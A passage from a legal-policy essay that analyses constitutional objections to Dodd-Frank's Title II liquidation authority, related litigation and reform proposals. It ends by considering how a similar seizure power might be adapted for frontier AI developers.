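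A firm deadline would help. The Supreme Court accepted a schedule of up to 90 days in *Mallen*, and in that time a judge could hear experts on both sides and rule while much of the business was still intact. Single point of entry makes this more practical for a large banking group than for an ordinary bank, because the bridge company would hold the shares in the group's subsidiaries for months. If Congress barred all but urgent sales during the first 90 days, a judge could order the FDIC to return the shares. The group might still struggle to borrow after the government had publicly called it a failure, but its owners would recover more than a claim for damages.

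Congress could also answer the due process objection without giving up the early check by keeping the one-day hearing and adding a full one afterwards. Merrill and Merrill want to eliminate the early hearing because its secrecy and deadline also raise objections under Article III and the First Amendment, which a second hearing would not resolve.

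## Objections from judicial power, free speech and bankruptcy uniformity

Besides due process, critics of Title II have invoked the Constitution's limits on what Congress may ask of a court, what it may forbid people to say, and how it may write bankruptcy law.

### Horton's argument that Congress bypassed the courts

Article III of the Constitution gives federal judicial power to courts whose judges have life tenure and a protected salary. Law professor Brent Horton argued in *How Dodd-Frank's Orderly Liquidation Authority for Financial Companies Violates Article III* (2011) that Title II takes power away from those courts. In a profile by Fordham University, where he taught, Horton gave the example of a company like AIG that runs short of cash. Such a company could once have reorganized under Chapter 11 or merged with another firm, but the Treasury can now move it into a liquidation run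 by the FDIC. Horton said that resolving such companies, which get their charters from the states, "has traditionally been the job of Article III judges."

The argument depends on a distinction between private and public rights. A private right is held by one person against another, such as a claim for breach of contract. In *Northern Pipeline v. Marathon Pipe Line* (1982) and *Stern v. Marshall* (2011), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let bankruptcy judges enter final judgment on certain claims of this kind, because those judges lack Article III protections. Public rights arise between the government and people subject to its authority, and Congress may let an agency decide disputes over them.

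If seizing a company decides private rights, an Article III judge would need real control over the case. The Justice Department's *Whether a Bankruptcy Judge's Appointment of a Special Master* (2026), an opinion on proposed court rules, requires an Article III judge to have "total control" over some functions in bankruptcy disputes over private rights. A judge who must defer to the Secretary and finish within a day lacks that control. An April 2010 post on Credit Slips raised a similar concern about the Senate's bankruptcy panel, whose answer to a single question would determine which legal system handled private contract rights.

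Merrill and Merrill think Horton puts the seizure in the wrong category. A federal official starts the case, a federal agency becomes receiver, and federal law sets the standards, all to protect the wider economy. The seizure affects private claims only as a consequence. Justice Department lawyers leaned the same way in 2010. They saw no categorical Article III bar to the Senate's panel, because it would have answered one narrow question in a case involving the government, and Article III courts could have reviewed the answer.

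The Supreme Court made this classification less secure in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), when it held that a defendant can demand a jury if the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, and treated public rights as a narrow exception. *Jarkesy* probably does not create a jury-trial objection to the seizure itself, because appointing a receiver is a traditional remedy of courts of equity, which sat without juries.

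A bigger problem for Horton's argument is that the enacted text gives the contested petition to an Article III court. Creditors who later sue over rejected claims also go to such a court, which apparently decides without deferring to the FDIC. Horton is right that judges have little role between those two stages, but the same is true when the FDIC closes a bank.

In *Resolution, Orderly and Otherwise*, Lubben counts Horton among the critics who overlook how a financial company differs from a manufacturer. A financial company's main asset is the trust of its trading partners, which can vanish in a crisis. That gives Congress a good reason to want a fast procedure, but it doesn't settle whether judges or officials must run it.

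### A court that approves more than it may examine

Merrill and Merrill's own Article III argument is nearly the opposite. They accept that Title II leaves the formal decision with a court, but object that Congress denied the court the means to make it. The judge's order starts a liquidation that is lawful only if all seven of the Secretary's findings are sound, yet the judge may examine only two. They write that Title II "commandeers the court to lend its prestige and legitimacy" to an administrative process. They expect judges to be more receptive to this objection than to the due process one, because it concerns the judges' own independence.

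Merrill and Merrill found little precedent. *Hayburn's Case* (1792) concerned a law that asked federal judges to decide which disabled veterans deserved pensions but let the Secretary of War revise their answers. Several judges refused, because a ruling that an official can set aside is only advice. Under Title II, the Treasury Secretary may refile a rejected petition but cannot overrule the judge, who also rules on the new version. Merrill and Merrill therefore rely on a looser similarity. In both cases, they argue, the judges contribute little and the executive gains the appearance of a court's approval.

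Merrill and Merrill also quote Justice Douglas, who dissented in a 1959 case about a steel strike. If a court only stamps the government's papers, he wrote, its function "rises to no higher than an IBM machine." They say his colleagues disagreed with him about the statute but not about the principle. Even so, the decision helps the government, because the majority upheld a law that let the President seek a court order halting a strike for 80 days and held that the court's role was a proper use of judicial power.

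A company could answer that the judge in the steel case had to decide whether the strike endangered national health or safety. Under Title II, the judge may not consider the equivalent question of whether the company's failure would endanger financial stability.

The government's main reply is that Congress often narrows what a court may review. In extradition, for example, a judge decides whether the treaty and the evidence allow the person's surrender, and the Secretary of State then decides whether to surrender them. Congress could also have allowed no review at all before a seizure, as it does for banks. Merrill and Merrill's draft cites a 1936 appeals court ruling that the Comptroller's appointment of a receiver was generally not reviewable.

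But keeping a case away from a court is different from giving the court the case and forbidding it to consider part of the law. Justice Rutledge drew that distinction in his dissent in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). The majority allowed courts to convict merchants of breaking wartime price rules without considering whether the rules were valid, partly because the merchants could have challenged the rules earlier in a special court. *Yakus* therefore supports narrow review when a challenge can be brought in another court, but Title II provides no other court for challenges to the remaining five findings.

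Merrill and Merrill suggest that courts could review the other five findings under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act lets people challenge a final agency decision when they have no other adequate remedy in court. The Secretary's determination looks final because it ends the Treasury's own process and leads to the seizure. A judge could review the findings under seal and on a fast schedule.

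Title II names two reviewable findings, which counts against Merrill and Merrill's reading because it implies that Congress barred review of the others. They would consider this conclusive if there were no constitutional problem. Even with that problem, their reading is a stretch because it would restore most of the review that the Senate removed. The company's lawyers would also have to think of it within 24 hours, although a judge could raise it unprompted.

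### Whether the reply survives the automatic grant

The power to narrow review doesn't obviously include the power to decide a case for the government because the judge needs another day.

The automatic grant makes the Article III problem smaller in one respect. If the judge never rules, no court has endorsed the seizure, and Merrill and Merrill acknowledge that the Secretary is then arguably the one who appoints the receiver. They even consider whether a judge could protect the court's dignity by refusing to rule. But the company would then lose its only hearing before the seizure.

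It also does not help a judge who wants to rule but is still reading the valuations when the deadline arrives. Congress has given that judge a case, then taken it away before a ruling and imposed a result it chose in advance.

The Supreme Court upheld a milder rule in *Miller v. French* (2000). Under that rule, prison officials could ask a judge to end an existing order about prison conditions. If the judge did not rule within 30 days, which the judge could extend to 90, the order was suspended until the ruling. The Court expressly left open whether a time limit could be so severe that it interfered with the judicial function.

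| | *Miller v. French* | Title II |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rule | 30 days, or up to 90 with an extension | 24 hours, with no extension |
| If the judge has not ruled | The old order pauses | The petition succeeds and liquidation begins |
| Can the same judge still decide? | Yes, and the pause then ends | No; the company must appeal |

Title II is a good candidate for the case the Court reserved. The government could answer that the appeal has no deadline and lets Article III judges examine the two findings properly. That answer would be stronger if the FDIC had to wait for the appeal before selling anything.

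The appeal also raises an Article III problem. Title II provides that the decision "shall not be subject to any stay or injunction pending appeal." If this meant that the appeals court could never undo the seizure, its ruling would be merely advisory, and Article III bars federal courts from issuing advisory opinions. Merrill and Merrill avoid this problem by stressing the word "pending." On their reading, a court may not suspend the receivership during the appeal but may set it aside at the end.

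The government's reply therefore defends narrow review fairly well but the automatic grant poorly. A court that found the automatic grant unconstitutional would not have to strike down all of Title II, because section 3 of the Dodd-Frank Act preserves the rest of the Act if a court invalidates one provision. Without the automatic grant, the Secretary would have to wait for the judge to rule, though the statute would still direct the judge to do so quickly.

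### Punishing true statements about a court case

Merrill and Merrill know of no precedent for threatening a defendant with prison for revealing true facts about a case the government brought against it. They imagine a company that believes it is on the President's "enemies list" because it did not contribute to his campaign. The company's best hope may be to tell the press before the judge rules, but directors who do so risk five years in prison.

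Baird and Morrison, whom the draft quotes, observed that officers and directors would probably be the last people to want the petition revealed. That is true of an honest petition against a failing company. Merrill and Merrill reply that the First Amendment rests on the assumption that the government will not always act in good faith.

Courts are most hostile to a "prior restraint", an order that forbids speech in advance, such as an injunction against a newspaper. The disclosure ban is not a typical prior restraint, because it is a criminal statute that punishes people after they speak. That difference may not help the government much, because the Supreme Court said in *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979) that punishing the publication of truthful, lawfully obtained information also requires a state interest of the highest order.

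A year earlier, in *Landmark Communications v. Virginia* (1978), the Court had decided a case much like one that could arise from a leak about a Title II petition. Virginia kept complaints against judges confidential and made it a crime to reveal them. A newspaper accurately reported that a named judge was under investigation, and a state court fined its publisher $500. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that Virginia could not punish an outsider to the proceeding for publishing the truth about it. The state's interest in protecting judges' reputations and the work of the commission that investigated them did not justify the punishment.

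Preventing a financial panic is a stronger interest, so the government could try to distinguish *Landmark*. But it would probably have to show that the particular story was likely to cause a panic, because the Court refused to accept the legislature's general prediction of danger. *Landmark* also left open whether a state may punish participants who break confidentiality, the question a company's directors would raise.

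*Butterworth v. Smith* (1990) partly answers it. Florida barred grand jury witnesses from ever revealing their testimony. A reporter who had testified about alleged misconduct by local officials wanted to write about it after the grand jury finished. The Supreme Court held that Florida could not stop him. But it limited its ruling to information he had before he testified, and did not decide whether he could reveal what he learned by taking part.

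Under *Butterworth*, a director has a strong claim to discuss the company's own loans, losses and dealings with lenders. The claim is weaker for the contents of the Secretary's petition, which the director knows only because the case exists. The Court drew a similar distinction in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984). It allowed a judge to bar a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained from its opponent through a lawsuit, but the paper could still publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere.

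### What the gag-order cases require

Merrill and Merrill think the closest comparison is national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from phone and internet companies without a judge's approval. The letters often forbid the recipient to reveal that they exist. In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), a federal appeals court accepted that this secrecy could serve a compelling interest, but held that the government must be ready to justify it in court by showing a good reason to expect harm from disclosure in the particular case.

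Congress revised the rules in 2015. A recipient who objects can now make the government defend a gag order before a judge, and the FBI must reconsider old orders, including when an investigation closes. An appeals court upheld the revised system in *In re National Security Letter* (2017), partly because it provided ways to end an order that was no longer needed. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, which would hear a Title II appeal, upheld an order that stopped Twitter from revealing a search warrant for Donald Trump's account. A judge had found specific reasons for secrecy, and the order lasted 180 days.

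Title II lacks these safeguards. The ban has no expiry date or procedure for lifting it, and nobody has to show that secrecy is necessary for the company in question. Merrill and Merrill give the example of a company that the market already knows is insolvent, where news of a petition might change very little. Title II also stops directors from speaking about the government's attempt to liquidate their own company, whereas a phone company that receives an FBI letter is usually not the target of the investigation.

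The government could defend the ban more easily for the first 24 hours, because a panic can do great damage, the ban covers little information, and a judge is already reviewing the case. That judge could ask the Secretary to justify secrecy at the start of the hearing and record the reasons, which would bring the ban closer to what *Doe* requires.

Merrill and Merrill reply that even a one-day gag violates the First Amendment, because the government must use the least restrictive means that works, and Congress could have avoided a gag by putting the hearing after the seizure. This is a serious argument, but speed and secrecy were not Congress's only aims. The Senate also wanted a judge to check the Secretary before the company lost control, and a later hearing cannot do that.

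### Whether the ban ends when the seizure becomes public

Most of the ban should lose its force once the FDIC takes over. A person can hardly "disclose" a seizure that is already in the news, and the case is no longer pending in the district court after it ends there. The main reason for secrecy is also gone, because the receiver can now stop most creditors from pulling out.

The sealed petition is a harder case. A former director might want to tell a newspaper that the Treasury had valued warehouses as if they were offices. The public would know about the seizure but not about that mistake, so under a literal reading of the ban, the director could still be disclosing the petition. Courts generally read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor and avoid readings that raise constitutional doubts. A judge would therefore probably hold that the ban no longer applies, although the court's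 file might remain sealed.

If the Secretary loses in court and drops the case, the disclosure ban still applies by its terms and still serves some of its purpose, because lenders might leave if they learned that the Treasury had called the company insolvent. But that would mainly harm the company, and its own directors would be the ones choosing to speak. In *Butterworth*, Florida's interest in protecting the reputations of people a grand jury had cleared did not save its permanent gag.

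The precedents suggest different results for different speakers:

| Speaker | Before the judge rules | After a seizure | After the Secretary gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury, FDIC or court employee | Ban probably valid | Probably valid for sealed material | Probably valid for sealed material |
| Company director | Probably valid if the judge finds secrecy necessary | Invalid for the company's own facts, doubtful for the petition | Probably invalid |
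| Journalist who obtained the news lawfully | Doubtful without proof of likely harm | Invalid | Invalid |

Government employees have weaker free speech claims because they accept secrecy as a condition of their jobs. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for approval before publishing it.

Merrill and Merrill think a creditor who merely wants to hear about possible petitions probably cannot challenge the ban in advance. Someone who had spoken or planned to would have to bring the test case, and few directors would be willing to do so.

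### Uniform laws on bankruptcy

The Constitution lets Congress pass "uniform Laws on the subject of Bankruptcies throughout the United States." The founders explained very little about this power, which gets one sentence in the *Federalist Papers*. For a long time the Supreme Court read the clause as a rule about geography. In *Hanover National Bank v. Moyses* (1902), it allowed a federal bankruptcy law to protect different property from creditors in different states, because the law followed the same principle everywhere.

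*Railway Labor Executives' Association v. Gibbons* (1982) added a second limit. Congress had passed a law requiring the estate of the bankrupt Rock Island Railroad to pay benefits to workers whom other railroads did not hire. The Court would not uphold the law under Congress's power over interstate commerce, because that would have made the uniformity rule meaningless. It struck the law down because it applied to only one debtor. State legislatures had once passed private bills to help particular debtors, and the Court concluded that the uniformity rule was meant to stop Congress from doing the same.

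Under *Gibbons*, Congress can still treat classes of debtors differently or respond to a regional problem. The Court had earlier upheld a special law for the failing railroads of the Northeast and Midwest.

In *Siegel v. Fitzgerald* (2022), the Court applied the clause to fees. Congress had sharply raised the quarterly fees on large Chapter 11 cases in 88 of the 94 federal court districts. The other six, in Alabama and North Carolina, used a different system for supervising bankruptcies and adopted the increase later, and only for new cases. The trustee liquidating Circuit City, an electronics chain that had filed in Virginia, paid $632,542 instead of $56,400. The Court unanimously held the increase unconstitutional because Congress itself had divided the districts and could not use that division to charge similar debtors different amounts.

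A uniformity challenge to Title II must first show that Title II is a bankruptcy law. This is fairly easy under *Gibbons*, which describes the bankruptcy power as covering laws that distribute a debtor's property among its creditors. The government might compare Title II with bank receiverships, which have long been handled outside the Bankruptcy Code. That comparison is weaker for a nonbank company that would have entered bankruptcy under the Code if the Secretary had not intervened.

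The challenger could then attack the executive's choice of companies. Suppose two insolvent lenders have identical balance sheets. One fails in a calm market and reorganizes under Chapter 11, where its managers may keep their jobs. The other fails during a panic, and the Secretary sends it to the FDIC for liquidation. The law that applies to each depends on the Secretary's prediction about financial stability, which no court may review. Horton compared the government's approach to systemic risk with Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it" remark about pornography.

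Merrill and Merrill add that if *Gibbons* bars Congress from singling out one company, Congress cannot let an official do it instead. They also note that the government may use Title II so rarely that it amounts to a special law for one debtor, but they doubt that a court would go that far.

That seems right, because Congress wrote Title II in general terms for a defined class of companies, and the two lenders in the example do differ in the danger they pose to others. *Siegel* gives the objection some support because it shows that the Court will enforce the clause, but the case concerned an arbitrary geographic distinction. The challenge would be much stronger if the Secretary sent one company to the FDIC and left a nearly identical rival in bankruptcy during the same panic.

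The uniformity objection is weaker against the FDIC's power to pay similar creditors different amounts. Title II makes such payments an exception to a rule of equal treatment. Merrill and Merrill think the Bankruptcy Clause protects debtors from being singled out and probably does not require equal treatment of creditors. They suggest that a law could pay creditors by lottery and still apply uniformly to every debtor. Such a law would be foolish and might violate another part of the Constitution, but it would not resemble the laws in *Gibbons* or *Siegel*.

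A challenger who won might also get little relief. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that companies that had paid the fees held unlawful in *Siegel* were not entitled to refunds, because Congress had since made the fees equal. A company already in liquidation could argue that this ruling does not apply to it, since changing the law for future cases would not help it.

### How the objections rank

The First Amendment objection is the strongest on existing law, at least for a journalist or for a director after the case has ended. *Landmark* and *Butterworth* are close precedents, and the ban's lack of an end date is hard to defend. But this objection is the least likely to save a company from seizure, because a court could strike down the ban, or overturn a conviction under it, and leave the seizure in place.

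The Article III objection comes next. It is a good argument against the automatic grant but only a fair one against narrow review, and no precedent directly supports either argument. But the objection matters more to the company, because a judge who accepted it during the hearing could refuse to let the deadline decide the case.

The uniformity objection is the weakest of the three. The Supreme Court would have to extend *Gibbons* to accept the complaint about how officials choose companies, and the complaint about unequal payments has even less support. Uniformity is also the hardest objection for Congress to fix. Moving the court's review to after the seizure would answer the judicial power and free speech objections, but officials would still choose which companies to take out of bankruptcy. Merrill and Merrill doubt that Congress could write precise rules for that choice in advance, though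 they think it could easily narrow the FDIC's power to pay some creditors more than others.

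## Why no court has ruled, and the changes Congress has considered

No court has decided any of these objections, because the government has apparently never seized a company under Title II. Judge Ellen Huvelle wrote in *State National Bank of Big Spring et al v. Geithner et al* (2013) that nobody had yet invoked it. No seizure had become public by late 2026, and the FDIC would find it very hard to hide one. But the disclosure ban could keep a rejected petition secret, so a Secretary could have filed one without the public knowing.

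### The bank failures of March 2023

Title II had been law for more than twelve years when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, but regulators used an older power, the "systemic risk exception." The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000, and in 2022 the two banks together held an estimated $231.1 billion in uninsured deposits. Normally the FDIC must close a bank in whatever way costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. The exception lets it spend more when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability.

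Officials feared that uninsured depositors at other banks would also withdraw their money, so they used the exception to guarantee every deposit. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the projected cost at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 other banks. The exception requires the same three approvals as Title II, but it does not require a judge's approval.

This choice is limited evidence of officials' willingness to use Title II, which excludes insured banks and so was not available for either bank. Officials could have considered it for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, which filed for bankruptcy a week after the bank failed. By then the depositors were safe, and a Secretary would have struggled to argue that the parent's bankruptcy threatened the country's financial stability. The episode suggests that officials who can calm a panic by protecting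 depositors will do that first, and that their success removes the grounds for using Title II on the rest of the group.

Officials had invoked the exception five times during the 2008–2009 crisis, never for a bank in receivership. They used it to guarantee part of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open, and to justify two programs that healthy banks could join. Congress responded in 2010 by limiting the exception to banks in receivership. The Congressional Research Service warns that officials with such broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", though it accepts that the 2023 guarantee may have prevented a wider run.

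### Eleven states and their pension funds

Eleven states tried to get a ruling without waiting for a seizure. They joined a lawsuit that a small Texas bank and two advocacy groups had brought against several parts of the Dodd-Frank Act. The states, including Texas, Ohio and Michigan, challenged only Title II.

The states' pension funds held bonds issued by large financial companies. The states argued that under the Bankruptcy Code, a bondholder could count on equal treatment with other creditors of the same rank, but Title II lets the FDIC pay some of them more than others. They compared their property rights to a bundle of sticks and claimed that the Act had removed one. They claimed a present injury, even though no company had failed, because a rational investor would prefer a bond that guaranteed equal treatment.

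Federal courts require a plaintiff to have standing, which means a concrete injury that has already happened or is about to. The dispute must also be ripe, so it cannot depend on events that may never occur. Huvelle dismissed the states' claims on both grounds on August 1, 2013. She held that nobody has a property right in the current wording of the Bankruptcy Code. For the states to lose money, a company in which they had invested would have to fail, the Secretary would have to seize it, and the states would have to recover less than in bankruptcy despite the liquidation floor. She added that some creditors might do better under Title II because it aims to get more for the company's assets.

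The appeals court agreed two years later. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew* (2015) that it was "premature" to consider how the government might use the power in the future. The states had also failed to show that their bonds were currently worth less. Under their theory, almost any investor could challenge any bankruptcy law before any bankruptcy. Kavanaugh quoted Merrill and Merrill on this point, although they are among Title II's leading critics.

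A rough calculation shows why a present loss would be hard to prove. Suppose a pension fund holds $100 million of a company's bonds, and the company has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. If it fails, there is a 20 percent chance that officials use Title II, and if they do, a 10 percent chance that the FDIC favors other creditors in a way that costs the fund a tenth of its claim. The expected loss is $1,000 a year, or a thousandth of one percent of the investment, far too little to detect in the price of a bond.

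In the same opinion, the court let the Texas bank proceed with its challenge to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because the bureau already regulated the bank, which had to spend money complying with the bureau's rules. Title II's seizure powers impose no comparable expense on a company until officials use them.

### Three routes to a constitutional ruling

| Route | Who could use it | Main obstacle | What winning would bring |
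|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against the petition | The company, if its directors refuse consent | At most 24 hours to argue and decide | The company stays in its owners' hands, at least until an appeal or a new petition |
| Lawsuit or motion after the seizure | The company, its creditors and its shareholders | The bar on restraining the receiver, and the sale of assets | Possibly only money |
| Lawsuit before any petition | Nobody has yet succeeded | Standing and ripeness | A ruling before a crisis |

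A company that raises the Constitution at the sealed hearing faces a real injury but has almost no time. The judge can reject the petition without considering the Constitution if the Secretary's figures are unreasonable. To rule for the company after accepting those figures, the judge would have to strike down part of an Act of Congress overnight, while the Treasury warned of a financial collapse. Judges on appeal would have more time, but the FDIC would be selling assets in the meantime.

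After a seizure, creditors and shareholders can also point to a real loss. The states feared that Title II would keep them out of court even then. Huvelle disagreed, because limits on judicial review do not ordinarily stop people from challenging the statute itself. The D.C. Circuit noted that the government had acknowledged that the states could try to raise their arguments after a seizure. The court cited *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though the statute left dismissals to the agency's director.

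The government's acknowledgment would help a creditor get a hearing. But Dodd-Frank bars courts from restraining the receiver, so a creditor who won the constitutional argument might still collect only damages.

Someone could instead ask the district court to reopen its judgment. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this when a judgment is void. In *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa* (2010), the Supreme Court limited that ground to certain jurisdictional errors and to cases where a party had no notice or opportunity to be heard. The company could argue that one day was not a real opportunity to be heard, but it did receive notice and could appear. Creditors have the better argument because they received no notice, but the rule covers only parties and their representatives, so creditors would first have to persuade the judge to let them into a case that had already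 ended.

A lawsuit filed before any petition would be the most useful, because the court could take its time. The best plaintiff would be a company that expects the government to seize it soon. But to prove that the threat was imminent, the company would have to tell the court that regulators thought it was failing, and lenders who read the complaint might pull their funding. Once the Secretary had made the determination, mentioning it in a public complaint could also be a crime. The company could ask to sue under seal, but if it sued before the determination, it would still have to show that the Secretary was about to make it.

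A similar power would probably face the same difficulty. If nobody can challenge a seizure power until officials use it, the first court to consider it will do so during a crisis. That favors the government, since few judges would want to be blamed for a collapse. But until then, officials must prepare for an emergency without knowing whether their plan is lawful.

Congress cannot ask the courts for advice, but it could require officials to designate the companies they might seize and give those companies duties before any seizure. The D.C. Circuit presumed that a bank harmed by a "too big to fail" designation would have standing to challenge it. A court might still refuse to consider the seizure power, because a plaintiff needs standing for each claim. For instance, a 2016 Treasury rule requires large financial companies to keep records of their derivatives for use in a Title II case. A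 company could probably challenge that rule over its cost, but that would not necessarily let it challenge a seizure that may never happen.

### Repeal, or bankruptcy first

Congress could fix the procedure without waiting for a court. In June 2017 the House voted to abolish it by passing the Financial CHOICE Act, but the Senate never passed the bill. It would have repealed Title II and amended bankruptcy law to handle failing financial companies. According to the Congressional Research Service, supporters argued that bankruptcy would protect taxpayers better and make investors more careful.

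President Trump had asked the Treasury that April to study the same question. The Treasury published its report, *Orderly Liquidation Authority and Bankruptcy Reform*, in February 2018. The Treasury criticized Title II for giving officials "far too much unchecked administrative discretion" but wanted to keep it for emergencies. It feared that private lenders might not finance a huge bankruptcy during a crisis. It also expected that, without Title II, foreign regulators would impose new requirements on the overseas businesses of American banks.

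The Treasury wanted most failing financial companies to go through a new Chapter 14 of the Bankruptcy Code, based on a proposal from Stanford University's Hoover Institution and on bills in both chambers of Congress. A company would file for bankruptcy and ask a judge to transfer its businesses to a bridge company. Its trading partners could not end their contracts, including derivatives, for up to 48 hours. The transfer could not take place in the first 24 hours, which would leave about a day to complete it.

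The bridge company would leave behind the old firm's shares and most of its unsecured borrowing. A trustee would hold the bridge company's shares for the old firm's lenders and shareholders. The plan closely resembles single point of entry, except that a judge would approve the transfer and the Treasury would not lend any money.

Under Chapter 14, the judge would also have to find it more likely than not that the transfer was necessary to prevent serious harm to financial stability, a question that Title II does not let the judge consider. The Chief Justice would choose a panel of ten bankruptcy judges in advance to hear the cases. The Treasury suggested that Congress also consider using district judges and requiring the court to defer to the Federal Reserve on financial stability. That deference would reduce the judge's new authority.

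Under the House bills, only the company could start a Chapter 14 case, while a 2013 Senate bill would have let the Federal Reserve file as well. The Treasury expected Chapter 14 to make Title II a last resort, because a Secretary would find it harder to conclude that bankruptcy would do serious harm. But no court can review that conclusion now, so the new chapter would restrain a determined Secretary only if Congress also widened judicial review.

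### What the Treasury proposed for the courts

The Treasury proposed wider review, in which a court would consider all seven of the Secretary's findings under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. In the earlier example of an investor who offers a failing company $15 billion, the company could then argue directly that the Secretary had ignored a private rescue.

If the 24-hour limit stayed, this change would leave a judge who divides the time equally with less than three and a half hours for each finding, down from 12. The more the judge has to read, the more likely the government is to win automatically at the deadline.

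The Treasury offered Congress two ways to compensate for the short hearing. Congress could replace it with a full lawsuit after the seizure, much as the House's original bill had provided. It could also restore courts' ordinary power to suspend a decision during an appeal.

Alternatively, Congress could keep the one-day hearing as a safeguard against a clear abuse of power and strengthen the appeal. The appeals court would review the district judge's decision "de novo", or afresh, and could consider new arguments, which would help lawyers who missed something overnight. But the court would still have to defer to the Secretary's reasoned findings, which would limit the value of de novo review. The Treasury also did not propose stopping the FDIC's sales during this appeal, so the full lawsuit, in which a court could suspend the receivership, would better protect a seized company.

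Several other proposals addressed complaints from creditors like the eleven states. Under them, the FDIC could favor only suppliers whose services the business needed, and a bankruptcy court would decide creditors' claims. The Treasury also wanted to limit the forecasts behind a finding of "danger of default" to the next 90 days.

The Treasury also said it expected to reject any liquidation plan that did not count the FDIC's guarantees in full toward the FDIC's borrowing limit. For the commercial lender in the earlier example, the $55 billion of guarantees would then count as $55 billion instead of the $2 billion the FDIC expected to lose, and would no longer fit under the initial $40 billion cap.

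Sheila Bair, who headed the FDIC when Congress passed Title II, thought the extra hurdles to using it were "not necessary", according to American Banker's *Treasury endorses FDIC failure cleanup powers with caveats*. She still called the overall proposal balanced and thoughtful.

Congress has enacted neither Chapter 14 nor the wider judicial review. More recent measures concern insured banks. In January 2026 the FDIC repeated its plan to amend the rule that requires large banks to explain how the agency could close them (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The proposed rule would drop most of the required communications planning and keep the parts the FDIC considers most useful in an actual failure, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*.

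Congress changed the systemic risk exception in July 2026 through a housing law, *Public Law 119-101* (2026). A failed bank's regulator must now report to Congress on how it supervised the bank, and Congress's audit office must conduct a broader review. An earlier bill containing the audit provision, the *Systemic Risk Authority Transparency Act*, called for a first audit report within 60 days of the decision to use the exception and a second report 180 days later.

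## What would trigger a seizure of an AI developer

### Why Title II does not reach an AI company

The government could not use Title II today against OpenAI or Anthropic, however dangerous officials thought their models were, because neither is a financial company. To qualify as one, a company must get at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities. Under the FDIC's rule on this test in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*, data processing counts as a financial activity only if the data are "financial, banking or economic". Investment advice, tax preparation and economic forecasting also count, so an AI developer may well earn some financial revenue. Suppose a developer takes in $40 billion a year, including $6 billion from banks that run their accounts through its models and $2 billion from an investment-advice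 product. Its financial share is 20 percent, and it would need $34 billion of such revenue to qualify.

Title II also covers nonbank companies that a council of regulators has placed under Federal Reserve supervision. But the council can do this only to a company that passes a similar test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonbank companies “predominantly engaged” in financial activities* requires 85 percent of the company's revenue or assets to be related to financial activities. A young developer that rents its computers and has just raised a large sum may own little except cash and securities. It would presumably still fail the asset test, because the Dodd-Frank Act counts only assets related to financial activities, and this money is for training models.

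A solvent developer also does not meet the default test. A developer with $80 billion in cash, $20 billion in debts and a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon meets none of the four descriptions of default. A developer that cannot pay for its data centers meets at least one, even if its models are harmless.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a financial trigger in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They object that both companies promised to serve humanity and then gave in to market incentives. A takeover when investors lose faith would address that complaint but do little for safety, since a company may run out of money years before or after its models become dangerous.

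No published proposal appears to adapt Title II for AI developers, so any redesigned trigger is an inference from the statute. Even *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a deliberately broad legal memo, does not include Title II among the dozen or so authorities in its abstract.

### Seven findings for a different danger

Each of the Treasury Secretary's seven findings has a rough counterpart for an AI developer.

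| Title II finding | National security version |
|---|---|
| 1. The company is in default or in danger of default | The company has lost control of a dangerous model, or probably will within a short stated period |
| 2. Its failure, handled under other law, would seriously harm financial stability | Leaving it to its managers and existing law would probably lead to a catastrophe of a kind the statute lists |
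| 3. No viable private alternative exists | Neither the company nor its investors, partners or cloud providers can and will remove the danger |
| 4. The effect on creditors, trading partners and shareholders is appropriate | The danger justifies the effect on owners, staff and customers |
| 5. Using Title II would reduce the harm, considering its cost and the risk of encouraging recklessness | A takeover would reduce the danger, after counting the new risks it creates |
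| 6. A regulator has ordered the company to convert its convertible debt | Officials have tried lesser orders, or can show that these would fail or come too late |
| 7. The company is a financial company | The company is a frontier AI developer |

The third and fourth findings need the least rewriting. For the third, a private alternative could be a cloud provider that stops running a model, or a partner that takes over its security. For the fourth, Title II lists creditors, trading partners and shareholders but covers customers only under "other market participants". Customers would matter much more in the seizure of an AI developer, because hospitals, government offices and other businesses may rely on the company's models every day.

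The fifth determination Dodd-Frank requires, that a seizure would reduce the harm, is harder to apply to AI. It includes considering whether seizures encourage reckless lending, but with AI that matters less than the chance that companies would hide evidence that could get them seized, or avoid looking for it. A takeover may also drive away the researchers who know how to control the model.

### Which companies the law would cover

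In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best-developed case for regulating companies rather than models. As an example, they suggest covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

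Lawmakers have more often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that nobody agrees on what to count. For instance, a training run may fail halfway and restart, or a company may use a great deal of compute to generate training data.

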